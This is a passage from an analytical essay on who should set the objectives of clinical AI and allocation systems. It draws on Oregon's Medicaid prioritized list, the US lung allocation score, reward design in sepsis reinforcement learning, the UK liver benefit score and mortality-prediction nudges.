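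The data could also be worse for some patients than for others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalized patients. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of a long history of mistrust. A model that treats the absence of such an order as a wish for every possible treatment would count distrust of the hospital as a preference about how to die.

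People who have made these decisions for a relative seem fairly open to help. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor but wanted to control how it was used. The other five said they would not use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

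The most promising use of the software may be to draft an advance directive while the patient is still well enough to correct it, an idea that Earp and colleagues credit to two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style. If the software wrongly predicted that the cancer patient would choose A, she could correct it. Her corrections would go out of date like any other preference, but they would still come from her.

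### Preferences that the system helps to form

This view assumes that the patient has values for the system to find. The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe points out in *What is Clinical Medicine?*, on the Blog of the APA, that patients often lack fixed, known values and can make choices that work against the ones they have. He describes two models of how a good doctor responds. In the interpretive model, the doctor helps the patient work out what they already value. In the deliberative model, the two discuss which health-related values are worth pursuing, and the patient may leave with different ones.

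Ben-Moshe's example is Diane, a leukaemia patient of the physician Timothy Quill. She had a 25% chance of survival with treatment and refused it. Quill had watched her fight alcoholism and depression, so he expected her to change her mind. He understood her decision only after several meetings. A predictor trained on Diane's history might well have made the same mistake, and it could not have corrected itself if she had already been unconscious.

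Software can shape patients' preferences even when nobody intends it to. The cancer patient might answer differently depending on whether she is asked how many months she would give up for more comfort or how much discomfort she would accept for more months. If her answer starts from a number already on the screen, whoever chose that number has influenced her treatment. Value-congruence would not reveal this, because a system that nudged her towards wanting A and then recommended A would get a perfect score.

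A developer could at least check whether the wording matters by asking the question both ways. If the answers are 2.3 and 2.8 months, both favour C and the difference is harmless. If they are 1.4 and 2.1, the system has no stable preference to work from. It should report this and leave the ranking to a conversation with her doctor, who will also influence her but can give reasons and listen to her objections.

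### Other patients' claims

The cancer patient's values can determine which treatment is best for her, but not whether she is entitled to it when someone else needs the same money, bed or organ. Mathison and Davis say that an account of medicine's goals is not a theory of justice. They note that a doctor may be unable to promote one patient's values because another has a stronger claim to a scarce resource, but they leave the question of whose claim is stronger to other arguments.

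A value-flexible system cannot fill this gap by adding up its scores across patients. In the example, a patient who would give up 1.75 months scores B half a point above A. If the developer doubled all her scores, B would be a full point ahead and the ranking would stay the same. The size of the difference therefore can't be meaningfully compared with another patient's. The QALY makes patients comparable by giving them all the same scale and usually the same public weights, but this ignores some of the differences in their values.

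Patients would also have a reason to exaggerate if their stated values affected what they could get. If a patient knew that the system reserved an expensive drug for people who prized every month of life, it would be against her interest to admit that she was undecided. Surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* had a related worry, that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

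Keeping the two decisions separate can limit these problems. The payer decides which treatments to fund for patients in her condition without looking at her answers, and the system ranks the funded treatments by her values alone. If the payer funds only B and C, she will get B or C even if she would have given up almost anything for the extra months with A. Her values don't affect which treatments are funded, so the payer needs some other way to justify its choice to her.

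## The view that a public procedure should set the objective

A cancer patient who wants every month she can get will probably never agree that a payer was right to fund B and C but not A. The payer might still persuade her that it chose fairly. Some philosophers think a fair choice is the most anyone can offer when people disagree about what medicine is for, and that a public procedure should settle the priorities that theories of medicine have left open. A developer who accepted this view would adopt an objective chosen by a fair process, rather than try to work out the right one herself, and would give people a way to challenge it.

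The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the best-known version of the argument in the 1990s, with American health insurers in mind. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A health plan either pays for a drug or doesn't, and only one patient can have a particular heart.
2. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, or a great benefit to a few people against small benefits to many. General principles are too vague to settle these disagreements.
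3. People who lose by a decision deserve a reason for it, and they have no reason to accept that somebody else's theory of medicine is the true one.
4. They can accept a fair way of deciding, even if they would have decided differently.

A decision can be legitimate without being correct, just as a voter can think the wrong candidate won and still accept her as mayor.

Daniels and Sabin called their standard accountability for reasonableness. *Accountability for reasonableness*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, explains that nobody has to fix the principles of rationing in advance, but that decision-makers must give reasons which all parties can eventually accept as relevant. The standard has four conditions, which a developer could apply to her choice of objective:

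| Condition | What it requires | What it could mean for the cancer system |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Decisions rest on reasons that fair-minded people accept as bearing on patients' needs | Patients' reports of hard months under A could justify its low quality weight, but A's low profit margin could not |
| Publicity | Anyone can find out what was decided and why | The developer publishes the reward function and the raters' instructions, and the hospital publishes its prompt |
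| Revision and appeal | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it | A patient or doctor can dispute the 0.50 for A and get an answer |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold | An outside body checks, so that nobody has to take the developer's word |

None of these conditions favours A, B or C. A public panel could satisfy all four and then tell developers either to maximize QALYs or to ask each patient what she wants. The theory is about who should choose among the other views and how.

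The case for a common procedure is also stronger when patients have to share something, such as a budget, a supply of organs or a program's default settings, because they need some way of deciding together. If the payer funds all three treatments and the cancer patient knows which she prefers, it is hard to see why anyone else should vote on her choice.

NICE already works somewhat like this, publishing its reasons and hearing appeals. Two American bodies went further by trying to turn public priorities into a single ranking, which is closer to what a developer needs.

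### Oregon's list

In 1989 about one in six Oregonians had no health insurance. The state legislature decided to open Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty level, and to control the cost by covering fewer treatments instead of fewer people. It set up a commission to rank treatments from most to least important. The members were five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of people who buy or use health care. Legislators would fund the list from the top down until the money ran out, but could not change the order.

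The commissioners found no earlier attempt to copy, according to DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, who both worked on the programme. They paired each condition with a treatment, and in May 1990 they ranked the pairs by a formula, with the lowest result first:

cost ÷ (net benefit × years of benefit)

Net benefit was the amount by which treatment raised a patient's quality weight, so the formula gave a cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). In a 1992 report, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, gave the example of surgery for chronic ear infections. The surgery cost $1,500 and raised quality of life by 0.241 for 69 years, so each QALY cost about $90. Terdal (2024) later sent the report to Oregon legislators in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

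Clinicians estimated how likely each outcome was, and a telephone survey of 1,001 residents supplied the quality weights. Some of the weights were strange. On average, respondents took off nearly as much for stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea (0.370) as for a bad burn over large areas of the body (0.372). OTA found that more than a third of the responses were inconsistent.

The resulting ranking conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. Treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. By one account, the list might have covered tooth caps but not surgery for appendicitis.

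Bad data may explain some of these results, but the formula could produce them even with perfect data. Suppose a $50 treatment improves someone's quality of life by 0.02 for ten years, which works out at $250 per QALY. A $12,000 operation saves a life and adds 24 QALYs, at $500 per QALY. The formula ranks the minor treatment first, which is correct if the goal is to get the most QALYs for the money, because $12,000 would treat 240 people and produce 48 QALYs. The commissioners were in effect refusing to let many small benefits outweigh a life. DiPrete and Coffman's explanation is that the formula measured what it cost to remedy a condition, but not how important it was to treat it at all.

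The commissioners then sorted the pairs into 17 broad categories and ranked the categories. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, on its value to a person who might need it, and on whether a basic package had to include it. They compared, debated and revised their scores. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Comfort care for the dying came seventh, infertility treatment fifteenth, and treatments that do little or nothing came last. The commissioners ordered the pairs within each category by net benefit, then moved individual treatments by hand. The final list had 709 pairs, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

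The commission's staff thought that the last step had affected about a quarter of the pairs. OTA found that 53% of the pairs had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100, and it concluded that the commissioners' judgement had determined the final order more than the measured benefits had. This is a problem for the publicity condition because publishing good reasons for several hundred separate adjustments is much harder than publishing a formula that anyone can check.

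The list would also have been too coarse to help the cancer patient. Just over half of the pairs described the treatment only as "medical therapy" or "medical and surgical therapy", so A, B and C could all have been on the same line.

In 2006 Oregon's commission replaced the 17 categories with nine and gave each a weight. Maternity and newborn care got 100, prevention 95, comfort care 65, and treatment to control or cure fatal conditions 40. A new formula combined these weights with other scores, including up to 10 points for the healthy years lost to a condition and up to 5 for the suffering it causes. The Hastings Center had assigned no weights to its four goals. Oregon's process shows that a public body can set such weights, but not that another state would have arrived at the same ones.

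### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way. In August 1992 the Secretary of Health and Human Services, Louis Sullivan, rejected its first application, saying the list discriminated against disabled people. The Americans with Disabilities Act had come into force the month before.

The federal papers, which Terdal also reproduces, concentrate on the telephone survey. They argue that it had turned the public's stereotypes about disability into numbers. The commission's report had noted that people with experience of a problem thought it less severe than people without did. Oregon replied that the survey had made only a limited difference. But the state's own analysis found that if every survey weight had been 0.5, more than 120 services would have moved at least 30 places, and one would have moved 161. The department also objected to particular rankings.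 For example, it could see no medical reason to fund liver transplants for cirrhosis (line 366) but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol (line 690).

This is the most serious objection to relying on procedure, because Oregon's process was unusually open. The commission held 12 public hearings, volunteers ran 47 community meetings, and the survey reached people by dialling random numbers. If the department was right, this consultation helped put the prejudice into the list.

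Daniels and Sabin could reply that their first condition excludes such reasons, since a disabled person has no cause to accept that her life is worth less. They could add that the refusal was a successful appeal. Both replies seem right to me within the logic of their theory, but in making them Daniels and Sabin would concede something.

Someone has to decide which of the public's reasons count as prejudice, and it cannot be the public itself. A fair procedure therefore needs some limits set from outside it, such as a law against discrimination.

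Those limits can favour one goal of medicine over another. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the commission had to discard the survey, and federal lawyers would accept only two objective factors: whether a treatment prevents death and how much it costs. The federal analysis itself, however, describes a wide range of permissible factors. If DiPrete and Coffman are right, the attempt to protect disabled people from a biased measure of quality made survival the main objective measure of benefit. It also left more to the commissioners' discretion, because they could no longer use most of the outcome data.

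The federal government authorized the list in 1994. DiPrete and Coffman credit the programme with extending coverage to about 1.5 million people by 2007, but report that the funded part of the list cost about 90% as much as the whole. Much of the most expensive care ranked high, and the programme paid for diagnosis whatever the result. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*, no other state uses such a list, and the funding line has not moved since 2012.

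The federal government has told Oregon to stop using that line by 1 January 2027. Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) sets out how the state will comply. In 2026 the list had 641 lines, 470 of them funded. The list will remain a guide to which treatments are medically necessary, but the state will no longer be able to refuse a necessary treatment because it ranks too low. The agency expects the additional services to raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7%.

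### How the lung score got its weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American system for sharing donated organs, has kept its formula, a composite allocation score out of 100 that it has used since March 2023 to rank everyone waiting for a lung. The older system sorted candidates into groups, largely by distance, before comparing how ill they were. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) gives the example of a very sick candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor, who could not move ahead of a healthier one at 249.

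The committee that designed the score began by asking what weights the old rules implied, which nobody had examined before. For lungs from adult donors, analysts found that distance accounted for 81% of a candidate's priority, medical need and expected benefit together for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%.

The committee then invited patients, clinicians and the public to compare the possible aims two at a time, and a standard method turned their answers into weights. The 196 people who took part gave priority to children, to survival both before and after a transplant, and to candidates whose biology makes them hard to match. They cared less about efficiency, except for those who worked for the organizations that collect organs. (Pairwise judgements can also produce paradoxes when a group combines them.)

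Next came simulations of what different weights would do. The two most relevant scenarios both gave efficiency 10% of the score:

| Simulated result | Old system | Urgency and later survival weighted equally | Urgency weighted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 231 |
| Recipients who died within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.7% |
| Median distance from donor, nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 345 |

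The committee chose equal weights, which matched the preferences of the 196 participants, even though doubling the weight of urgency would have prevented another 29 deaths on the waiting list in the simulation. People had to decide whether those deaths mattered more than longer survival after a transplant, because the model could only estimate the consequences of each option.

The weights have since changed once:

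| What the score counts | Points in 2023 | Points since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being hard to match by blood type, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Efficiency, based on distance | 10 | 15 |

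Each component also needs a scale that turns a patient's condition into points. Survival after a transplant has a straight one: under the 2023 weights, each expected year is worth 5 points. Being a child was therefore worth as much as four years of expected survival, and having donated an organ as much as one. Urgency has a steep curve. If *s* is the share of the coming year that a candidate can expect to lose without a transplant, then

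urgency points = 25 × (25ˢ − 1) ÷ 24

Someone about to die gets all 25 points, while someone with six months left gets 4.2. The committee reasoned that losing a day takes away a quarter of the remaining chances for a person who can wait four days, but only a hundredth for a person who can wait a hundred days.

Suppose one candidate can expect to live 30 days without a transplant and two and a half years with one. Another can expect six months without and four and a half years with. The first scores 18.9 for urgency and 12.5 for survival after transplant, a total of 31.4. The second scores 4.2 and 22.5, a total of 26.7, and so ranks lower. If the committee had split the same 50 points so that survival counted twice as much as urgency, the totals would have been 29.3 and 32.8, and the second candidate would have ranked higher.

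No component of the score measures quality of life. This avoids the dispute that Oregon had over disability, but a year of struggling for breath after a transplant counts as much as a comfortable one.

In early results reported by RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, fewer candidates have died or come off the list since the score took effect. The most urgent 5% were about a third as likely to die waiting as under the system used before 2017. These results compare different periods, so better medical care may account for part of the improvement.

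The simulations failed to predict that candidates with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, would receive fewer transplants. OPTN changed the points for blood type in September 2023. The revision condition is meant to correct mistakes like this one.

The May 2026 change is harder to defend. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that an increase in organs going to patients out of sequence correlated with the introduction of the score. In November 2025 the network's board voted to raise the weight of efficiency from 10% to 15%, so that lungs would travel shorter distances and hospitals would have fewer reasons to depart from the ranking. The board used an emergency procedure, with public comment to follow. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

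Besides making the five-point increase, the board replaced the scale for distance. A candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score about 2.8 points less than one at the donor's own hospital, and now scores 11.25 points less. That gap used to equal the points given for about seven months of expected survival after a transplant, and now equals the points for almost two and a half years. Someone who looked only at the published weights would miss most of this change, and the same could happen with a clinical AI whose developer published its weights but not its scales.

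Patients and doctors who commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* in May 2026 objected to the procedure as much as to the result. Several wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. One patient cited a letter in which 17 patient groups complained that nobody had consulted the public beforehand and that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk candidates. Another commenter pointed out that the board had waited six months to put its emergency measure into effect. The board did publish its reasons, and they are relevant, since a ranking cannot protect patients if hospitals ignore it. But the board used a single vote to alter weights that had taken years of consultation to set.

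### A constitution for clinical AI

Unlike Oregon and OPTN, a chatbot that answers patients' questions isn't rationing anything, but its makers have still decided what counts as a good answer. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) propose in *Alignment Plausibility* that the health professions and people with lived experience of illness should help decide this by writing what they call a clinical constitution.

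The idea builds on constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write down a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Those judgements then train the system. Williams and colleagues think that current constitutions are too general for clinical work. A principle of being helpful doesn't specify that a model should withhold reassurance from an anxious user when it would help him keep avoiding what he fears. They also worry that companies profit when people keep talking to a chatbot, whereas good therapy often involves some friction. Explicit values would at least give a clinician, a regulator or a user from another culture something definite to challenge.

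They believe most of the content already exists in professional codes and therapeutic frameworks. Their examples are putting long-term wellbeing before immediate reassurance, autonomy before dependency, and honest engagement before agreeing with whatever the patient believes. Doctors have long disputed the ends of medicine, but their codes mostly govern conduct, on which agreement is easier. Two oncologists can be equally honest with the cancer patient and equally respectful of her autonomy while one recommends A and the other C.

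Williams and colleagues argue that, where disagreement remains, the constitution should set a minimum standard of acceptable behaviour and, above that, allow a defensible range of therapeutic stances rather than impose a single doctrine. The range would be adapted to the people the system serves.

In the cancer case, the floor would prohibit the system from hiding the survival figures, letting the patient believe that A will cure her, or encouraging her to rely on it instead of her family. But all three treatments would remain within the defensible range, and she may well ask which one the system recommends. If the constitution gives no rule for choosing within the range, the model's training data and raters will determine the answer, as they do now. If the rule is to follow her values, that is the view that each patient should set the objective. A range is a reasonable way to handle disagreement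 in a conversation, where the system can explain several positions, but it does not rank the options.

Doctors may also disagree about where the floor should be. In Illinois, where assisted dying is now legal, one group of doctors would put helping a patient request the drugs below the floor, and another would put it within the range. Williams and colleagues intend the approach for health care in general, but they write mainly about mental health, and the examples from therapy may not apply to other kinds of care. Putting long-term wellbeing before reassurance makes sense for a man with panic attacks, but a woman with eight months to live has good reason to want some comfort now.

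A good constitution could still fail in training. The model that judges the answers stands in for the values, and a reward model then imitates its judgements, so errors can enter twice. If commercial incentives shaped the judging model too, the system would be marking its own work. Williams and colleagues therefore want evidence at three levels, modelled on the codes, training and supervision that society relies on for human therapists:

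- the values that the developer has specified;
- the training that is supposed to instil them;
- the monitoring that would detect drift or slow harm, such as growing dependence over months of conversations.

They use the term "alignment plausibility" for a convincing case at all three levels. The name comes from biological plausibility, the argument that a drug or device works through a known causal pathway. Regulators already expect to see that argument. The case for alignment plausibility would cover the whole product, not only the model inside it, as used for a defined purpose in a defined population. Regulators have some reason to be interested. Australia's regulator has said that general-purpose AI used for a medical purpose may count as a medical device, and that developers must either prevent such use or show that it is safe.

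This could provide the enforcement that Daniels and Sabin's theory requires, but it would be fairly weak. Williams and colleagues would leave the choice of measures largely to the developer, although regulators could set minimum expectations. They acknowledge that the science needed to check such claims is immature, but think a demanding standard would encourage people to develop it. Their proposal has no results yet because the clinical constitution has not been written.

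### Who takes part

Whoever writes the procedure will have to decide whom to invite. Oregon tried to make its community meetings representative of each county and publicized them in English and Spanish, but only about 1,000 people came, and roughly two-thirds of them were health workers. The list they discussed would govern the care of people on low incomes. The 196 people who compared priorities for allocating donor lungs were volunteers, most of whom had heard about the exercise through transplant organizations. Staff who collect organs valued efficiency more than the others did, so a different mix of volunteers would have produced different weights.

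Random selection would solve part of this problem. But Oregon's telephone survey used random selection, and federal officials condemned that part of the process. The survey represented the average resident reasonably well but disabled residents badly, because most of the people judging life in a wheelchair had never used one. OTA noted that there was no national agreement on whether average opinions should count for more than those of people who use a great deal of health care. Somebody has to decide this before a procedure's first meeting.

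Williams and colleagues give a role to people with lived experience, which should help with conditions that people live with for years. This is harder with incurable cancer, because nobody who has been through the last months of treatment A can join a panel. Bereaved relatives can, but the relatives in the Japanese breast cancer study put more weight on prolonging life than the patients did. The organizers could recruit patients during treatment, but they would need to replace them often, and those with the worst symptoms would be the least able to attend.

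## How far the chosen end changes what a clinical system does

The choice of objective matters in practice only if it changes what a system does, whether a profession, a panel or the patient makes that choice. The example of treatments A, B and C can't show whether it does, because the example was designed to make the ends conflict. Systems that people have built are a better test. McDougall objected to how Watson for Oncology ranked treatments, but for several other systems there are figures on how the objective affected recommendations or patients.

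### Cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many health systems use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example, which predicted how much each patient would cost. Its designers assumed that sicker patients cost more.

That is generally true, but cost also depends on access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later analysis of the same problem, explains that white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients and so had higher costs. Black patients were therefore less likely to get a place than white patients with the same need. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, correcting the fault would have raised Black patients' share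 of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Better predictions would not have solved this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. It compares total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as targets. An insurer drawing up a budget would want the first, and one trying to save money would want the second. A clinic looking for its sickest patients would do better with the third. A woman with a single condition that is agonizing but cheap to treat would rank low on all three, so a programme meant to relieve suffering would need a different target.

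Need is also an imperfect target if the aim is to help the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Someone with eight chronic conditions may need a lot of care but gain little from a care manager's phone calls.

The findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. They are also only indirect evidence about disputes over medicine's goals, because hardly anyone would defend giving extra care to the people who can already get it most easily. Still, the choice of target changed who received help, even though the designers and their critics wanted much the same thing.

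### Survival as a reward in sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of both. It worked as follows:

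1. The researchers took the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients and split them into blocks of four hours.
2. An algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups, or states, of similar patients.
3. In each state the system could choose among 25 combinations of doses.
4. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, and the system learned which combination had the highest expected reward in each state.

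The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that survival was best among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones. This may be because the recommendations were good, or because doctors departed from them mainly in patients who were harder to treat.

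Jeter and colleagues criticized the system in 2019, partly because they thought its objective should give more weight to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had rewarded survival at 90 days "as this is what matters to patients". They said that trials comparing blood pressure targets had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival.

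This is a good argument against treating blood pressure as a proxy for survival, but it doesn't show that survival is all patients care about. A reward based only on survival is the same for a patient who leaves hospital after a week and one who is still on a ventilator on day 90.

Jeter and colleagues also questioned how anyone could know the system was better than doctors, since it had not treated any patients. Researchers estimate this from old records by giving weight to patients whose treatment matched the system's advice. When Jeter and colleagues applied the method to a policy of giving no drugs at all, that policy usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues answered that only the healthiest patients had received no drugs, so the estimate for that policy was bound to be favorable. They said the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because it recommended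 higher vasopressor doses on average. Their reply is fair about one source of bias, but it also shows how easily the method can credit a policy for its patients' good health.

Most of the sickest patients die despite the usual treatments, so those treatments get low values. A rare treatment can get a high value because a few patients who received it happened to survive. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites this as a way such systems could learn to recommend dangerous treatment. Komorowski and colleagues had excluded rare treatments to prevent this, and report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended doses. In the other 237 states, the system recommended doses that at most 5% of patients had received.

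None of this shows what a different reward would have done. Tan, Chan and colleagues came closer in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026). They trained several systems with the same algorithm on the same records of 25,370 intensive care stays, changing only the reward. One version rewarded survival alone. Another learned its reward from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model scored each patient's course from 1 to 5 based on the summary, and the reward function was trained to give higher totals to patients with higher scores. On 150 summaries, the language model's scores agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with each other.

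The table shows how closely each reward tracked what happened to patients, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Survival reward | Reward learned from summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.64 | −0.57 |
| Days alive without organ support, first week | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Condition on discharge | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Fluid given | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Vasopressor given | −0.15 | −0.30 |

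The systems trained on the two rewards looked about equally good on survival. Patients were more likely to die the further their doctors departed from the advice, and the increase was similar for both systems. But doctors' agreement with the system trained on summaries was more strongly linked to quick recovery and lighter treatment, and the pattern held, more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. If this is right, a hospital could choose the gentler system with few or no additional deaths.

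Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations. The result for lighter treatment may also be partly an artifact of the comparison. If a system recommends low doses, patients who received high doses were by definition treated differently from its advice, and they will often be the sicker ones. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for everything that happened afterwards.

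Their five-point scale also reflects one side of the dispute over the ends of medicine. It places every survivor above every patient who died, so survival in a near-terminal condition scores 3 and no death can score more than 2. A rapid death that doctors might have prevented scores 1, while a death after a long illness that resisted treatment scores 2. Someone who thinks medicine should pursue a peaceful death might well reverse those two scores. With the summaries, the reward can include recovery and the burden of treatment, but only within limits set by whoever wrote the scale.

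Even a developer who cares only about survival could have good reason not to use it as the reward. *medR* (2026) argues that death is too noisy a signal to learn from, since robust patients survive poor treatment and very sick ones die despite good care. It therefore rewards signs that the patient is stabilizing and uses mortality only to check the result.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, with norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (*JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning on data from 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals to work out when to add it.

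In Lesnick's summary, the model would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81).

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, examined the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and, among other things, added 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell. These numbers weigh death against dose reductions, but nobody derived them from evidence about what trade-offs patients would accept. Because the small rewards can add up, a patient whose dose fell 21 times before she died would have a positive score on these two items alone, before any discounting.

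Choosing the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards, involves another value judgement. The model used 0.99, so a reward is worth 1% less for each step it lies in the future, and a death 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its penalty. With a factor of 0.5, the same death would keep about a millionth of its penalty, and the system would optimise almost entirely for the next few hours.

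Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested discount factors between 0.90 and 0.99, and tried weighting the parts of the reward equally. Murray and colleagues reply that equal weights make death count for even less, and ask for a version in which the small rewards can never outweigh death. Until somebody runs that version, it is hard to say how much of the gap between 87% and 31% comes from the medical evidence and how much from the points.

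They also find the projected benefit surprisingly large. In randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with a margin of error that includes no effect. A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho may help show whether starting vasopressin early saves lives, regardless of how the model arrived at that advice. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, the trial compares starting the drug at a lower and a higher threshold and counts deaths within 28 days.

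### The horizon in the UK liver score

The objective affects how doctors treat each patient in sepsis, but in transplantation it affects which patient gets treated. Before March 2018, a British transplant centre that received a liver chose the recipient itself. Since then, as *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes, a national scheme has offered named patients livers from brain-dead donors. Super-urgent patients and some other groups come first, and a Transplant Benefit Score helps rank adults on the ordinary waiting list.

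The designers considered three objectives. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation that compared them with the old system:

- need, which favours patients who would die soonest without a transplant;
- utility, which favours those who would live longest after one;
- benefit, which is the difference between survival with a transplant and survival without.

Benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population, so the scheme adopted it. But "life gained" can mean different things, and the score counts only life gained within a fixed time horizon.

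Suppose the horizon is five years and three patients, with invented figures, need the same liver:

| Patient | Years expected within the horizon, without and with a transplant | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 66, liver failing fast | 1.0 and 4.2 | 3.2 | 9 |
| Aged 28, liver failing more slowly | 2.5 and 4.7 | 2.2 | 27 |
| Aged 50, liver cancer | 3.5 and 4.5 | 1.0 | 11 |

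The oldest patient ranks first over a five-year horizon and last over a lifetime. A young patient's main advantage is the decades she could live after a transplant, and the five-year horizon excludes nearly all of them. It also disadvantages the patient with cancer, because his liver still works fairly well. Without a transplant he would probably live through much of the five years, and most of the harm from the tumour would come later.

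Designers have a practical reason to choose a short horizon, since predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. Some people would also object to a lifetime measure because it would nearly always put the young first. But a designer who chooses either one is taking a position on whose extra years count, even if the reasons for the choice are statistical.

A benefit score with a well-chosen time horizon does not necessarily disadvantage cancer patients. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues for judging patients with and without the most common liver cancer on the same benefit scale. It reports that patients with this cancer still do better on waiting times, transplant rates and deaths under existing policies that give them priority in other ways. It also says that people still disagree about whether to consider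 benefit at all, because some are uneasy about basing the decision on survival after the transplant.

All the objectives in the simulation were about length of life. A scheme that also counted how ill patients feel while they wait might produce yet another order.

### Predicting death to prompt a conversation

A system that predicts death can serve ends other than preventing it. At the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics, an algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days, and researchers used the estimates to encourage clinicians to talk with patients about what they understood, wanted and feared. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of this approach. Nine clinics adopted the system in stages, in random order. Each week clinicians received an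 email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', and a list of up to six patients at high risk. Clinicians who hadn't opted out also got a text message on the morning of such a patient's appointment.

After 16 weeks, serious illness conversations took place at 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients, up from 3.6%. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 20,506 patients at the clinics over 40 weeks and found that most of the increase lasted. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last month and hospice use did not change significantly.

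The fall in late treatment is less certain than it looks. The odds fell by about 30% in the raw figures, but by an estimated 75% after adjustment for clinic and period. Among patients the algorithm had flagged, the change was smaller and not statistically significant. The trial also did not measure quality of life, so it cannot show that patients were more comfortable or that their care suited them better.

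The software in the trial could have served other ends without any change to its predictions or their accuracy. A hospital focused on survival might have used the list to offer closer monitoring or another round of treatment, and a payer might have used it to refuse expensive drugs.

The right threshold would have been different, though. The trial flagged patients with at least a 10% risk, which under the formula for treatment thresholds implies that a needed conversation does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm. About 35% of the flagged patients died by the end of the follow-up, and most did not. That many false alarms is acceptable when each one means an awkward talk with an oncologist, but would be indefensible if each one meant losing chemotherapy.

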